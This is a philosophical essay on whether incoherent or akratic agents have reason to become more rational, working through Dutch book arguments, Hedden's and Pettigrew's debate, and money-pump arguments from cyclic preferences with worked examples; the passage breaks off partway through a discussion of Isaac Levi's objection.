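# Whether every self-interested agent has reason to become more rational: Dutch books, akrasia and the claim of a categorical imperative

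## The argument and the notions it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences should fit together, and what the agent should choose given them. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to some of the field's best-known arguments, someone whose beliefs or preferences do not fit together can make choices that each look fine to her but together leave her with less of what she wants than she could have had. Philosophers of practical reason, who study what people have reason to do, disagree about what follows from this. On the most ambitious view, every agent has reason to become more rational, even one who cares about nobody else. Some defenders of this view add that such a reason is a categorical imperative, an unconditional command of the sort on which Immanuel Kant founded morality, because it holds whatever the agent wants.

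Suppose Mara cares only about how her own life goes. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to a dry day, and she will bet either way at those odds. This leaves her open to a Dutch book, a pair of bets that together lose her money whatever the weather. She also believes that swimming before work would be best for her bad back, and every Sunday she resolves to go the next morning, but she stays in bed. When a friend points all this out, Mara agrees and asks why she should change.

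It is an odd reply, and it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Brunero, in *Rationality and Normativity*, imagines someone who shrugs off criticism in the same way: "I'm irrational. So what?" Telling such a person that rationality requires consistency gets nowhere, Brunero points out, because fashion has its requirements too (no socks with sandals) and she can ask why she should care about either. Mara will not listen to moral reasons, and she has just waved away the rules of rationality. What remains is what she wants, and the argument starts there:

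1. An incoherent or akratic agent is liable to get less of what it wants than it could have had.
2. That liability gives the agent a reason to remove it, whatever the agent wants.
3. The means of removing it is to change the agent's decision procedure, the standing way in which it turns beliefs and preferences into choices.
4. So every agent has reason to become more rational.
5. A reason that holds whatever one wants is a categorical imperative.

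An agent is incoherent, in the sense of step 1, if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability or its preferences are circular. It is akratic if it intentionally acts against its own judgement of what it is best to do. Mara is incoherent because of her odds and akratic because of what she does on Mondays. "Every agent" in step 4 presumably means every agent who falls short of perfect coherence and self-control, which is nearly everyone, since a perfect agent would have nothing to remove. Step 5 uses Kant's terms. A hypothetical imperative commands something as a means to an end and binds only an agent who has that end. A categorical imperative binds an agent whatever its ends.

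The early steps follow a general pattern, which Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, describes as a way of settling which of several competing procedures of choice is rational. The theory of rational choice takes an agent's goals as given, so the natural test of a procedure is success in the agent's own terms. Failing this test rules a procedure out, and passing it makes the procedure rational. Edward McClennen, a critic of standard decision theory, named this doctrine pragmatic foundationalism. He relied on it, as did David Gauthier, who made a similar attack on standard game theory. Verbeek thinks both halves of the doctrine are false. One of his grounds is David Velleman's objection that picking a procedure because it succeeds is already an exercise of rational choice, so whoever does it must have assumed some procedure beforehand. Mara, for example, would have to use her present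 way of deciding to pick a better one.

The word "liable" in step 1 matters because a loss alone doesn't show that a decision was bad. Verbeek compares one dollar for certain with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 dollars. The ticket is worth ten dollars on average, so it is the better choice for someone who cares only about money and is neutral about risk. Nine times in ten it pays nothing, but that would be bad luck. So Mara's friend proves little by showing that she lost money last week. He has to show that her own attitudes expose her to losses she could have avoided without knowing more about the weather.

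The move from step 1 to step 4 relies on the common philosophical view that if there is reason to reach an end, there is reason to take the steps that lead to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a case that shows why this view needs care. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the ticket costs more than the job would pay, and a merchant ship offers free passage. Flying would get him there, but he ought not to fly. Step 3 is also worded as if Mara had only one means. She could instead give up betting, or pay a neighbour to drag her to the pool. Either would cut her losses without changing how she decides.

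### Credence, preference and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for what one is certain is false to 1 for what one is certain is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Many economists instead identify a person's preferences with her dispositions to choose. In their usage, Mara prefers her bed, since that is where she stays, so what she does in the morning cannot go against her preferences. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, so a person can choose against her preference. The part of the argument about akrasia needs preference in this sense.

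Utilities are numbers that represent preferences, with a higher number for the preferred option. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). These numbers give only the order of the options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how far apart the options are.

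Suppose a man going for a walk cares about three outcomes. The best is a dry walk with his hands free, the worst is a soaking, and in between is a walk with an umbrella, which he finds equally comfortable in rain and sunshine. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst 0. If he would be just as happy with the umbrella walk as with a gamble that has a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst, the umbrella walk has a utility of 7. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, because we could multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and still represent his preferences equally well. A utility of 7 therefore does not measure an amount of pleasure, and we cannot meaningfully compare it with another person's 7 without further assumptions.

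The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.4, then

without the umbrella: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

with the umbrella: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7

and he should take it. He should leave it at home only if his credence in rain drops below 0.3.

Mara's credences of 0.6 for dry and 0.6 for rain make her expected utilities unreliable. If her utilities are the same as the walker's, the umbrella walk comes out at 0.6 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.4, although it is worth 7 to her whatever the weather. Someone whose preferences run in a circle has no utilities at all. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, then A's utility would have to be higher than itself. It is therefore hard to read step 1 as the claim that incoherent agents get less expected utility than they could,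 since for these agents expected utility is either unreliable or undefined. Defenders of the argument need a plainer measure of loss, and the standard examples supply one. A person with cyclic preferences can pay for a series of trades that leaves her with the thing she started with (a money pump). She is then worse off by her own standards, because she has the same thing and less money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", meaning the rationality of fitting means to ends. Critics point to infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Much of that dispute lies outside the five steps, because step 1 requires only coherence, which is a weaker demand than maximising expected utility. According to Encyclopedia.com's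 *Decision Theory*, maximising expected utility is a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces, and rational people need only choose *as if* they had done the calculation. Mara could therefore become more rational in the sense of step 4 through better habits, without calculating expected utilities.

### Self-interest and preference

Utilities represent whatever the agent prefers, and a person may prefer that strangers flourish or that she never tells a lie. The idea that utility measures selfish advantage is a common misconception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory. The mistake is easy to make because economists so often model people as selfish.

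The confusion is somewhat understandable given the literature. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, discusses Gauthier's argument that rational people must act morally. Gauthier distinguishes utility from benefit, but Parfit finds that the distinction does not affect Gauthier's main arguments and reads him as relying on the Self-interest Theory, roughly the view that each person has most reason to do what would be best for herself. The distinction does matter to the five-step argument. A novelist may want to finish her book more than she wants to live long. If working through the night is good for the book but bad for her, what she wants conflicts with what is good for her, and step 1 concerns what she wants.

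One can check this by replacing Mara with Tomas, who has the same odds and the same failure to get up on Mondays, but wants only that the local animal shelter stays open. He bets to raise money for it, and each week he resolves to get up and walk the dogs. He loses the same money on the same pair of bets, and the dogs do not get walked. Steps 1 to 4 apply to him exactly as they apply to Mara, without any appeal to his own good. The example uses an egoist as a test, because an argument that works on someone with no concern for others does not rely on a hidden moral premise.

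"Whatever the agent wants" also covers harder cases than Mara, such as an agent who wants above all to live on impulse, or one whose wants are monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. On a desire-based theory of reasons, his desire gives him reason to take the means. On a value-based theory, reasons come from what is worth achieving, so he has no reason to take them. Suppose he is also akratic and keeps failing to act on his desire. A value theorist will say that this failure is a very good thing, and that nothing in his ambition gives him a reason to acquire more self-control. Step 2 as it stands needs something close to the desire-based theory, and anyone who rejects that theory can grant all the losses in step 1 without accepting step 2.

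### Being incoherent, being coherent and becoming coherent

People who discuss the argument tend to conflate three claims: that incoherence is a defect, that there is reason to be coherent, and that there is reason to become coherent. A person can accept any one of them and doubt the others.

The claim that incoherence is a defect is the easiest to believe. Brunero takes two characters from Kant, a physician who means to heal a patient and a murderer who means to poison a victim. Each gets distracted and never forms the intention to prepare what he knows he needs. Intuitively, both have gone wrong in the same way, even though we may be glad that the murderer did. But to call something defective is to assess it, and a clock that runs slow is a bad clock even if nobody has any reason to mend it. Some philosophers think that incoherence likewise shows that an agent is not working well, but that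 nothing follows from this about what the agent has reason to do.

The claim that there is reason to be coherent is much more contested. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denies that there are reasons to comply with the requirements of rationality in general. He thinks people feel pulled to comply because of their own beliefs about what they have reason to do, and those beliefs may be false. Gjelsvik, in *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, replies that even someone who treats reasons as basic, as Kolodny does, ought to count reasons to be rational among them. Brunero has an example that favours the doubters. A man believes that he ought to exercise today but akratically does not intend to, and his doctor has wisely forbidden it. If he brings his intention into line with his belief, he will become coherent, but he will probably make himself ill by exercising. He would do better to drop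 the belief, but the example shows that coherence does not always bring a benefit.

A defender may instead claim only that people have reason to be *disposed* to coherence, since it benefits them on the whole. But a reason to have a disposition does not guarantee a reason to act on it on each occasion. Brunero distinguishes the weaker view that there is always *some* reason to comply with rational requirements, which other reasons may outweigh, from the stronger view that one always *ought* to comply. Everyday criticism of people as irrational seems to presuppose the stronger view, but steps 2 and 4 need only the weaker one.

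Becoming coherent means changing oneself, and reasons for making a change can differ from reasons for being the way one would then be. If a millionaire offers Mara a fortune for believing that Lisbon is the capital of Spain, she has an excellent reason to make herself believe it, by hypnosis if necessary, but still no evidence that it is true. Reasons to change oneself depend on how burdensome the change is and how long one has to enjoy it. A woman with a day to live may hold odds as incoherent as Mara's and have no reason to spend the afternoon making them coherent.

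Step 4 is about becoming more rational, so it could be true even if Kolodny is right that nobody has a reason to be coherent as such. It would then depend entirely on what the change does for the agent, and that can differ according to whether she changes her conduct or her judgement. Mara can end her akrasia by getting up to swim on Monday, or by persuading herself that swimming does nothing for her back. Both would bring her judgement and conduct into agreement, but her back would still hurt if she only changed her mind about swimming.

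## Sure losses from incoherent beliefs

A bookmaker offers Mara two tickets, one that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. Her credence is 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, so she thinks each ticket is worth $6 and buys both at $6 each.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, bought for $6 | +$4 | −$6 |
| Dry ticket, bought for $6 | −$6 | +$4 |
| Both tickets | −$2 | −$2 |

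She has spent $12 and exactly one of the tickets will pay, so she loses $2 whatever the weather. The bookmaker knew no more about the weather than she did and needed to know only her prices.

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), remarked in passing that a cunning opponent could guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved this in 1937. He identified a person's credences with the odds at which she would bet, and he called them coherent if no set of bets at those odds is sure to lose. The origin of the name "Dutch book" is uncertain, as Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Philosophers mostly use the argument to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. In the five-step argument, it is used instead to show that Mara's credences are liable to make her lose something she wants.

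### The theorem and its converse

There are three laws of probability. No credence is below 0. A certain truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain, has a credence of 1. If two things cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Mara breaks these laws because her credences in rain and in a dry day add up to 1.2. They should add up to 1, since exactly one of the two will happen.

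According to the Dutch book theorem, if a person's betting prices break any of the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices is sure to lose her money. The proof shows how to construct such bets for each law, assuming that she will either buy or sell at her price. If she prices a $1 ticket on a certain truth at 90 cents, the bookmaker buys one from her and she has to pay out the full dollar. If her price is below zero, she will pay someone to take a ticket on which she may also owe a dollar. For the law about sums, suppose her credences in a horse race are 0.3 that Ajax will win, 0.2 that Bella will win and 0.6 that one of them will. She will sell the single tickets for 30 and 20 cents and buy the combined ticket for 60, which puts her 10 cents down before the race. If Ajax or Bella wins, she collects a dollar on the combined ticket and owes a dollar on one of the single tickets.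 If another horse wins, no ticket pays. Either way, she loses 10 cents. If her combined credence had been below 0.5, the bookmaker would have made the same trades in reverse.

The Dutch book theorem alone gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because it leaves open that coherent people are vulnerable to Dutch books too. As Hájek points out, everyone who breaks the laws of probability will die, but that is no reason to keep them, because everyone who keeps them will die too. The argument also needs the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It shows that if a person's betting prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices is sure to lose.

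The proof is short. Let p be a coherent person's credence in rain. If she buys a $1 ticket on rain for p dollars, she gains 1 − p if it rains and loses p if it doesn't, and her credence that it won't rain is 1 − p. The expected value of the bet is therefore

p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0

Selling the ticket reverses the signs, so the sale also has an expected value of zero. The expected value of several bets is the sum of their expected values, which is again zero. But if the bets together lost money in every possible case, their expected value would be an average of negative amounts, which can't be zero. So no set of these bets can lose money in every case.

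The proof doesn't work for Mara because she has no single set of weights for the average. Buying the rain ticket for $6 has an expected value of zero only if a dry day has a weight of 0.4, but for the dry ticket at the same price, that weight would have to be 0.6.

Both theorems are about betting prices. To reach a conclusion about Mara's beliefs, a defender of the argument must also assume that her credences determine her prices, that bets she would accept one at a time are also acceptable together, and that being open to a sure loss is a defect. Critics have attacked each of these assumptions.

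### From prices to beliefs

Mara can refuse every bet, and then she loses nothing to bookmakers, however incoherent her credences are. Adding the premise that she takes every bet that looks fair to her doesn't help the Dutch book argument, because that premise is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

Some defenders therefore imagine a person who must name her odds and then let an opponent choose the stakes and the side. If the opponent is out for profit and she cares only about money, she had better name coherent odds. But the odds she names need not match what she believes. Suppose she must bet on a formula that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, but if she names odds of 0.5, an opponent who knows the answer is certain to win. She may do better to guess and name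 0 or 1.

Money is also a poor measure of what people want. Hájek mentions someone who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it. Ramsey noticed that people can't be bothered with very small bets. The seller of a bet gets her money at once, while the buyer has to wait for any payout, so it can be sensible to buy and sell at different prices.

The usual remedy is to suppose that the bets pay out in utility instead of dollars. But the standard way of defining utilities, which also goes back to Ramsey, relies on a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she had coherent credences. Anyone who accepts those conditions as rational already has an argument for coherence, and Hájek worries that this makes the Dutch book redundant.

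A set of bets may be unacceptable even if each bet in it is acceptable on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might be equally willing to risk $2 on either of two bets that could win him the price of a newspaper, but he won't take both because he could end up walking home. Stating the stakes in utility instead of money helps only if the utilities of separate prizes add up. In an example from Hájek, the act of betting causes the problem. A man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour he should be less confident about her mood.

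The premise fails when there are infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will have to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. Each piece is worth taking, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

The premise looks doubtful even for Mara, who has only two tickets. If the bookmaker put both in an envelope and asked $12 for it, she would see at once that the envelope is worth exactly $10. He can only get her money by asking about the tickets separately.

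### Sure losses and sure gains

Even if Mara would buy both tickets, she may not have a problem, because she may never meet a bookmaker who offers them. Hájek observes that you can avoid the possibility of a painful death in Venice by never going there, but that possibility alone is hardly a reason to stay away. Whether you should stay away depends on how likely such a death is, and whether Mara has a problem likewise depends on how likely she is to meet the bookmaker.

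A sure loss can also be the best choice available. Losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. In a debate about bets spread over time, Patrick Maher argued that accepting a sure loss need not be irrational, but that choosing an act is irrational if another available act would turn out better in every case. Decision theorists call the worse act dominated. Mara fails this stricter test because keeping her $12 would have left her better off whether or not it rained.

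Some people are incoherent only because they don't know enough mathematics. A woman who has never heard that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem might give it a credence of 0.8. She might then bet against it, and she would be certain to lose because the theorem is a necessary truth. But a bookmaker who set out to exploit her would have to know something she doesn't, and her caution fits her evidence. Hájek takes the argument to be about an ideal agent who knows all of logic. For ordinary people, step 1 has to rest on losses like Mara's, which she could have foreseen with a little arithmetic.

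The theorem also shows that an agent with incoherent beliefs is open to sure gains. If Mara will sell at $6 as readily as she will buy, a generous bookmaker can buy both tickets from her. She collects $12, pays out $10 and is $2 up whatever the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek named this a Czech book. Being open to sure gains seems as good a reason to stay incoherent as being open to sure losses is to become coherent.

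Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept any bet that is fair *or favourable*, whereas the original argument considered only exactly fair bets. Unlike Mara, Ruth has credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in a dry day. She thinks each ticket is worth $5, so she sells both at $6 and makes the same sure $2. But she won't buy at $6, so she never suffers Mara's loss. Coherent people can therefore have sure gains when the prices are good, but only incoherent people accept sure losses. The proof of the converse theorem still works, because a sum of expected values that are all zero or more can't be negative.

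This removes the symmetry in general, but an egoist could still face a situation where incoherence pays. A benefactor might ask people to name their own odds and then trade at those odds to enrich them. Ruth would get nothing from him, while Mara would get $2 for every pair of tickets. If Mara knew about him in advance, she would do well to name odds even more incoherent than her own.

### Counting both outcomes

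Another objection applies even if Mara loves betting and values every dollar alike. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that she should judge a bet as she would judge any other act, by its expected utility, with her own credence as the weight on each outcome. For the rain ticket at $6 this gives

0.6 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.2

Refusing the ticket is worth 0, so she should refuse it, and she should refuse the dry ticket for the same reason. The most she should pay for either is $5, so the two together would cost her at most $10, which is what they are sure to pay. Her credences are as incoherent as before, but the bookmaker can't make his $2.

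The standard argument reached a price of $6 by giving a dry day a weight of 0.4, although Mara's credence in a dry day is 0.6. On Hedden's method, the fair price of a $1 ticket on a proposition is

credence in it ÷ (credence in it + credence in its negation)

This equals the credence only if the two credences add up to 1, a condition Hedden calls Negation Coherence. That condition follows from the laws of probability, so anyone who assumes it to defend those laws has assumed part of the conclusion.

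Hedden argues that the expected utility formula still gives a number when someone's credences are incoherent. Those who think expected utility makes no sense for such a person can call the number "schmexpected utility", and weighing outcomes by how likely one thinks they are seems just as natural under that name. De Finetti held that a credence of 0.6 is just a readiness to bet at that price. Hedden sees no motive for giving betting this special place, and he finds it simpler to have one rule for all acts.

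Hedden also has a case in which the credences are much stranger than Mara's and still no Dutch book is possible. Put in terms of a three-horse race, a man has a credence of 0.7 that Ajax will win and 0 that Ajax won't. He has a credence of 0.8 that Ajax or Bella will win, 0.8 that Ajax or Cato will win, and 0.9 that one of the three will win. He gives 0 to everything else. Any bet that would cost him money if Ajax won looks bad to him, because he gives some credence to the outcome on which he loses and none to the outcome on which he gains. He therefore takes no such bet, so no set of bets he accepts can lose in every case. Hedden concludes that the Dutch book argument works at best against people who already satisfy Negation Coherence.

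Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, doubts that Hedden's rule can be a strict requirement for incoherent people, because it can give them contradictory instructions. Suppose a man has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day. When he also considers wind, however, he has credences of 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, 0.3 in dry weather with wind and 0.3 in dry weather without wind. He has to buy one of two $4 tickets, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it is dry. If he considers only rain, his expected gain is $2 from the rain ticket and $0 from the dry ticket. If he also considers wind, it is $0 from the rain ticket and $2 from the dry ticket.

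Pettigrew suggests that an incoherent person may follow Hedden's rule, but may also pay the price that matches her credence in the proposition. Mara is then permitted to pay $6 for each ticket, and credences that even permit a sure loss are defective. Hedden would rather blame the man's credences than the rule, and Pettigrew accepts that this answer is available. He also admits that Hedden's rule is sometimes more sensible. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to pay $98 for a $100 ticket on the proposition, because she would risk $98 to win $2 on something she thinks is just as likely to be false as true.

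The permissive reply is too weak to support the five-step argument. Mara loses nothing by being permitted to pay $6 if she always follows Hedden's rule and pays no more than $5. Step 1 requires that following this rule would itself cause her a loss.

Pettigrew's other reply supplies one, and it doesn't need a Dutch book. He points out that a Dutch book is bad because refusing the bets would have been better in every case, and then shows that Hedden's rule can lead to the same kind of mistake in a single choice. The man at the races has to choose between these options:

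| | Ajax wins | Bella wins | Cato wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

Option A is better whichever horse wins. But the man values A at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6, and B at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, so he picks B.

The same thing can happen to Mara. She can have either $11 for certain or a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and $9 if it stays dry. She values the certain $11 at 11 and the ticket at 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 11.4. She therefore takes the ticket and ends up at least a dollar worse off than if she had taken the $11.

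She could have avoided this by counting the $11 separately for rain and for a dry day, which gives 0.6 × 11 + 0.6 × 11 = 13.2. Someone who always divided the possibilities as finely as she could would not make such mistakes, but she would have to ignore some of her own credences. Hedden can't easily demand this of her, because he allows in a footnote that it should be equally legitimate to lump together outcomes with the same utility. He uses the conflict between the two calculations to argue that at least some forms of incoherence are irrational.

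Pettigrew proves that people who follow Hedden's rule in this way always prefer the better option to a dominated one if and only if their credences are coherent credences multiplied by some constant between 0 and 1. Some incoherent credences meet this condition. For example, someone with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in a dry day and 0.6 in "rain or dry" ranks all her options just as Ruth does.

To deal with the woman who has credence of only 0.6 in "rain or dry" and 0 in "neither", Pettigrew describes Dima and Esther. Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99, and both have credence 0 that it will stay dry. On Hedden's rule, both should be willing to pay anything up to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to the outcome in which the ticket is worthless. Yet it is surely reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay $99 for it. If Dima may set her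 price by her credence in rain, even though she has no credence in its negation, then the first woman should be allowed to price "rain or dry" by her credence of 0.6. She will then sell a $10 ticket on "rain or dry" for $6, and is certain to lose $4. This last step depends on one's intuition about Dima, so it is weaker than the theorem.

### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of the argument take the Dutch book to illustrate a flaw the agent already has, whether or not anyone loses money. Ramsey complained that such a person's "choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Mara fits his description, since she would pay $12 for the two tickets one at a time but only $10 for the envelope. Brad Armendt, who defended this reading in 1993, called the flaw divided-mind inconsistency, meaning that someone gives the same thing two different valuations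 and both guide her choices. She would still have this flaw if she refused to bet or if the bookmaker chose not to exploit her.

But not everyone with incoherent credences has a divided mind. The woman with a credence of 0.8 in Fermat's Last Theorem may value every bet on it in only one way. The man with the bus fare also has a good answer to the charge, because for him taking two bets together is not the same as taking each one singly.

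Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, thinks that Ramsey and his followers wrongly place the fault in a person's preferences among bets. Suppose someone is more confident that she will have sausages tonight than that she will have sausages or soup. Her mistake is about dinner, and it would be odd to blame her betting preferences instead. Christensen therefore loosens the tie between credences and betting. On his view, a credence of two thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, meaning that, other things being equal, she should judge the bet to be fair. The credence doesn't consist in a readiness to bet at those odds, and she may have good reasons not to bet at all. But if her credences sanction a set of odds that anyone could see in advance would guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences. He doesn't claim that this argument is a conclusive proof.

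The main criticism is that preferences are hard to remove from the argument. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had made a similar attempt by defining a credence as the odds a person regards as fair, where "fair" means that neither side has an advantage. Maher argued in 1997 that they could not explain advantage without bringing back preference and utility. Christensen later restricted his argument to "simple agents", who want only money and value each dollar the same, and then extended the result to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a simple agent's fault lies in her credences *together with* her love of money, so the same credences might be harmless in someone who wants other things. The entry still accepts a more modest conclusion. If an agent's credences guide how she values her options in the standard way, then a Dutch book reveals a fault in her valuations,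 and one can find it without knowing how the bets will turn out.

Mara could accept all of that and stay as she is. Christensen says that if beings had beliefs but no preferences, something would still be wrong with those who were more confident of sausages than of sausages or soup. He may well be right, but that fault doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and steps 1 and 2 were supposed to start from what Mara wants. Calling her inconsistent is a criticism, but she has already said that she doesn't mind.

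Hájek recalls an earlier thought experiment of Christensen's in which a Bayesian Thought Police tortures everyone who violates the laws of probability. Violating them would then be irrational in a sense, but not in the sense that matters to a defender of probabilism. Mara, by contrast, would become coherent at once to avoid the torture, but has no interest in removing a flaw that never makes her worse off. To give her a reason to change her credences, one has to persuade her that they will lead her into enough choices like the one between $11 and the ticket to make the change worth the trouble.

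## Sure losses from cyclic preferences

It is 1955, and Ines holds an offer from a university. Contract A would make her a full professor at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead give her contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, Ines chooses the higher title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays so much more than A that she prefers C to A.

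The dean hints that for $20 he could let Ines have C instead of A, and she pays. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third $20 he swaps B for A. She is back where she started with $60 less, and since she still prefers C to A, he can begin again, which makes her a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a version of this story, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Mara lost money because her credences didn't fit together, but Ines knows exactly what each contract offers, and every swap gives her something she prefers to what she had.

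Reasonable people can have cyclic preferences. Imagine a man who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in his coffee, or between two and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar. But he can tell one lump from three, and he likes three better. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A democrat who always sides with the majority can also have cyclic preferences. If a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

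Ines could avoid losing money to the dean by never paying for anything. Gustafsson replies that if she really prefers C to A, she must be willing to give up something, perhaps something tiny, to get C. It needn't be money, but it must be something she cares about, because someone who doesn't mind losing money isn't irrational to lose it.

### Seeing the offers coming

Ines loses her $60 by treating each offer as if it were the last. If the dean alone knew that more offers were coming, her loss may show only that he was better informed. Suppose, then, he tells her in advance that he will offer her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at 1 cent each, and that he will stop as soon as she refuses. Let C−1 stand for contract C with 1 cent paid, B−2 for contract B with 2 cents paid, and so on. These payments are too small to change her preference between any two contracts, so she prefers A−3 to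 B−2, B−2 to C−1, and C−1 to A.

Decision theorists draw such a series as a decision tree, with a branching at each choice and an outcome at the end of each path. Ines can choose a path by backward induction. She works out what she would choose at the last branching, takes that as settled, works out the choice before it, and continues back to the present. Choosing this way is also called sophisticated choice.

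If Ines reached the third offer, she would choose A−3 over B−2. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−3, while refusing it would leave her with C−1. She prefers C to A, and A−3 is worse than A, so she would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C−1 and A, and she accepts it. She pays 1 cent for a contract she prefers to the one she had and then stops, so the dean can't get her to make all three trades. She still makes one trade, whereas critics of the money pump had suggested that a forewarned person would refuse to trade at all.

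### An exploiter who keeps asking

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, sets out a pump, which he first published in 2000, that works even on someone who sees it coming. The dean now makes three offers whatever Ines does, and if she refuses a trade, he comes back with the same one. What she ends up with depends only on how many trades she makes:

| Trades | Outcome |
|---|---|
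| 0 | A |
| 1 | C−1 |
| 2 | B−2 |
| 3 | A−3 |

She prefers each outcome in the table to the one just above it. One more trade moves her down a row, so she will accept the last offer however many trades she has already made.

If she has already made one trade when the second offer comes, accepting leads to A−3, because she will also accept the last offer, and refusing leads to B−2. She prefers A−3, so she accepts. If she has not yet traded, accepting leads to B−2 and refusing leads to C−1. She prefers B−2, so she accepts in that case too.

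So at the first offer she knows she will accept the other two, which means that accepting leads to A−3 and refusing leads to B−2. She accepts, makes all three trades, and ends up with contract A and 3 cents less.

She knew from the start that she could keep A for nothing by refusing three times. But she never faces a choice between A and A−3. If she refused any single trade, she would end up with B−2 instead of A−3, and she likes B−2 less. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with cycles of any length, repeated any number of times, as long as the total payments are too small to reverse any of her preferences.

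This reasoning assumes that Ines would trust herself to choose rationally even after making a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and end up with C−1, and that if she refused it, she would accept the other two and end up with B−2. She prefers B−2, so she refuses the first offer. Accepting it would then have been a mistake, so she expects to choose foolishly only after a mistake. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves after a mistake.

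In 2020 he and Rabinowicz published a pump that avoids the problem. The dean makes Ines up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one. He first offers to let her keep A for 1 cent. If she refuses, he offers her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C for A at no charge. At the last offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A−1 and B, and she prefers A−1. She pays the dean a cent to protect herself from her own later choices, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

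The argument no longer assumes that she would stay rational after a mistake. If refusing the first two offers were not a mistake, she would still trust herself to take C at the last one, and then refusing B would be a mistake after all. By the same reasoning, refusing the first offer is a mistake. If adding the same small sum to every outcome would leave her preferences unchanged, a longer series of such offers can lead her to pay over $1,000,000.

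Cyclic preferences can also make a person miss a sure gain. Suppose a dean offers Ines 1 cent to swap A for B, another cent to swap B for C, and a third to swap C back for A. He will stop as soon as she refuses. If she accepted every offer, she would have A and 3 cents. But she would refuse the last swap because she would rather keep C than go back to A. Knowing this, she would refuse to swap B for C, and so she refuses to swap A for B. Rabinowicz considers missing a sure benefit just as bad as accepting a sure loss. Step 1 of the five-step argument covers both, since either way she gets less than she could have had.

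### Whether she could have refused every offer

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that Rabinowicz's pump shows Ines to be irrational. At the first offer she can decide whether to accept or refuse, but she can only predict how she will answer the second and third. She therefore can't choose, at any one time, to refuse all three. In Levi's view, the dean is taxing her for her preferences, and giving them up to avoid the tax would be like deciding that grapes out of reach are sour.

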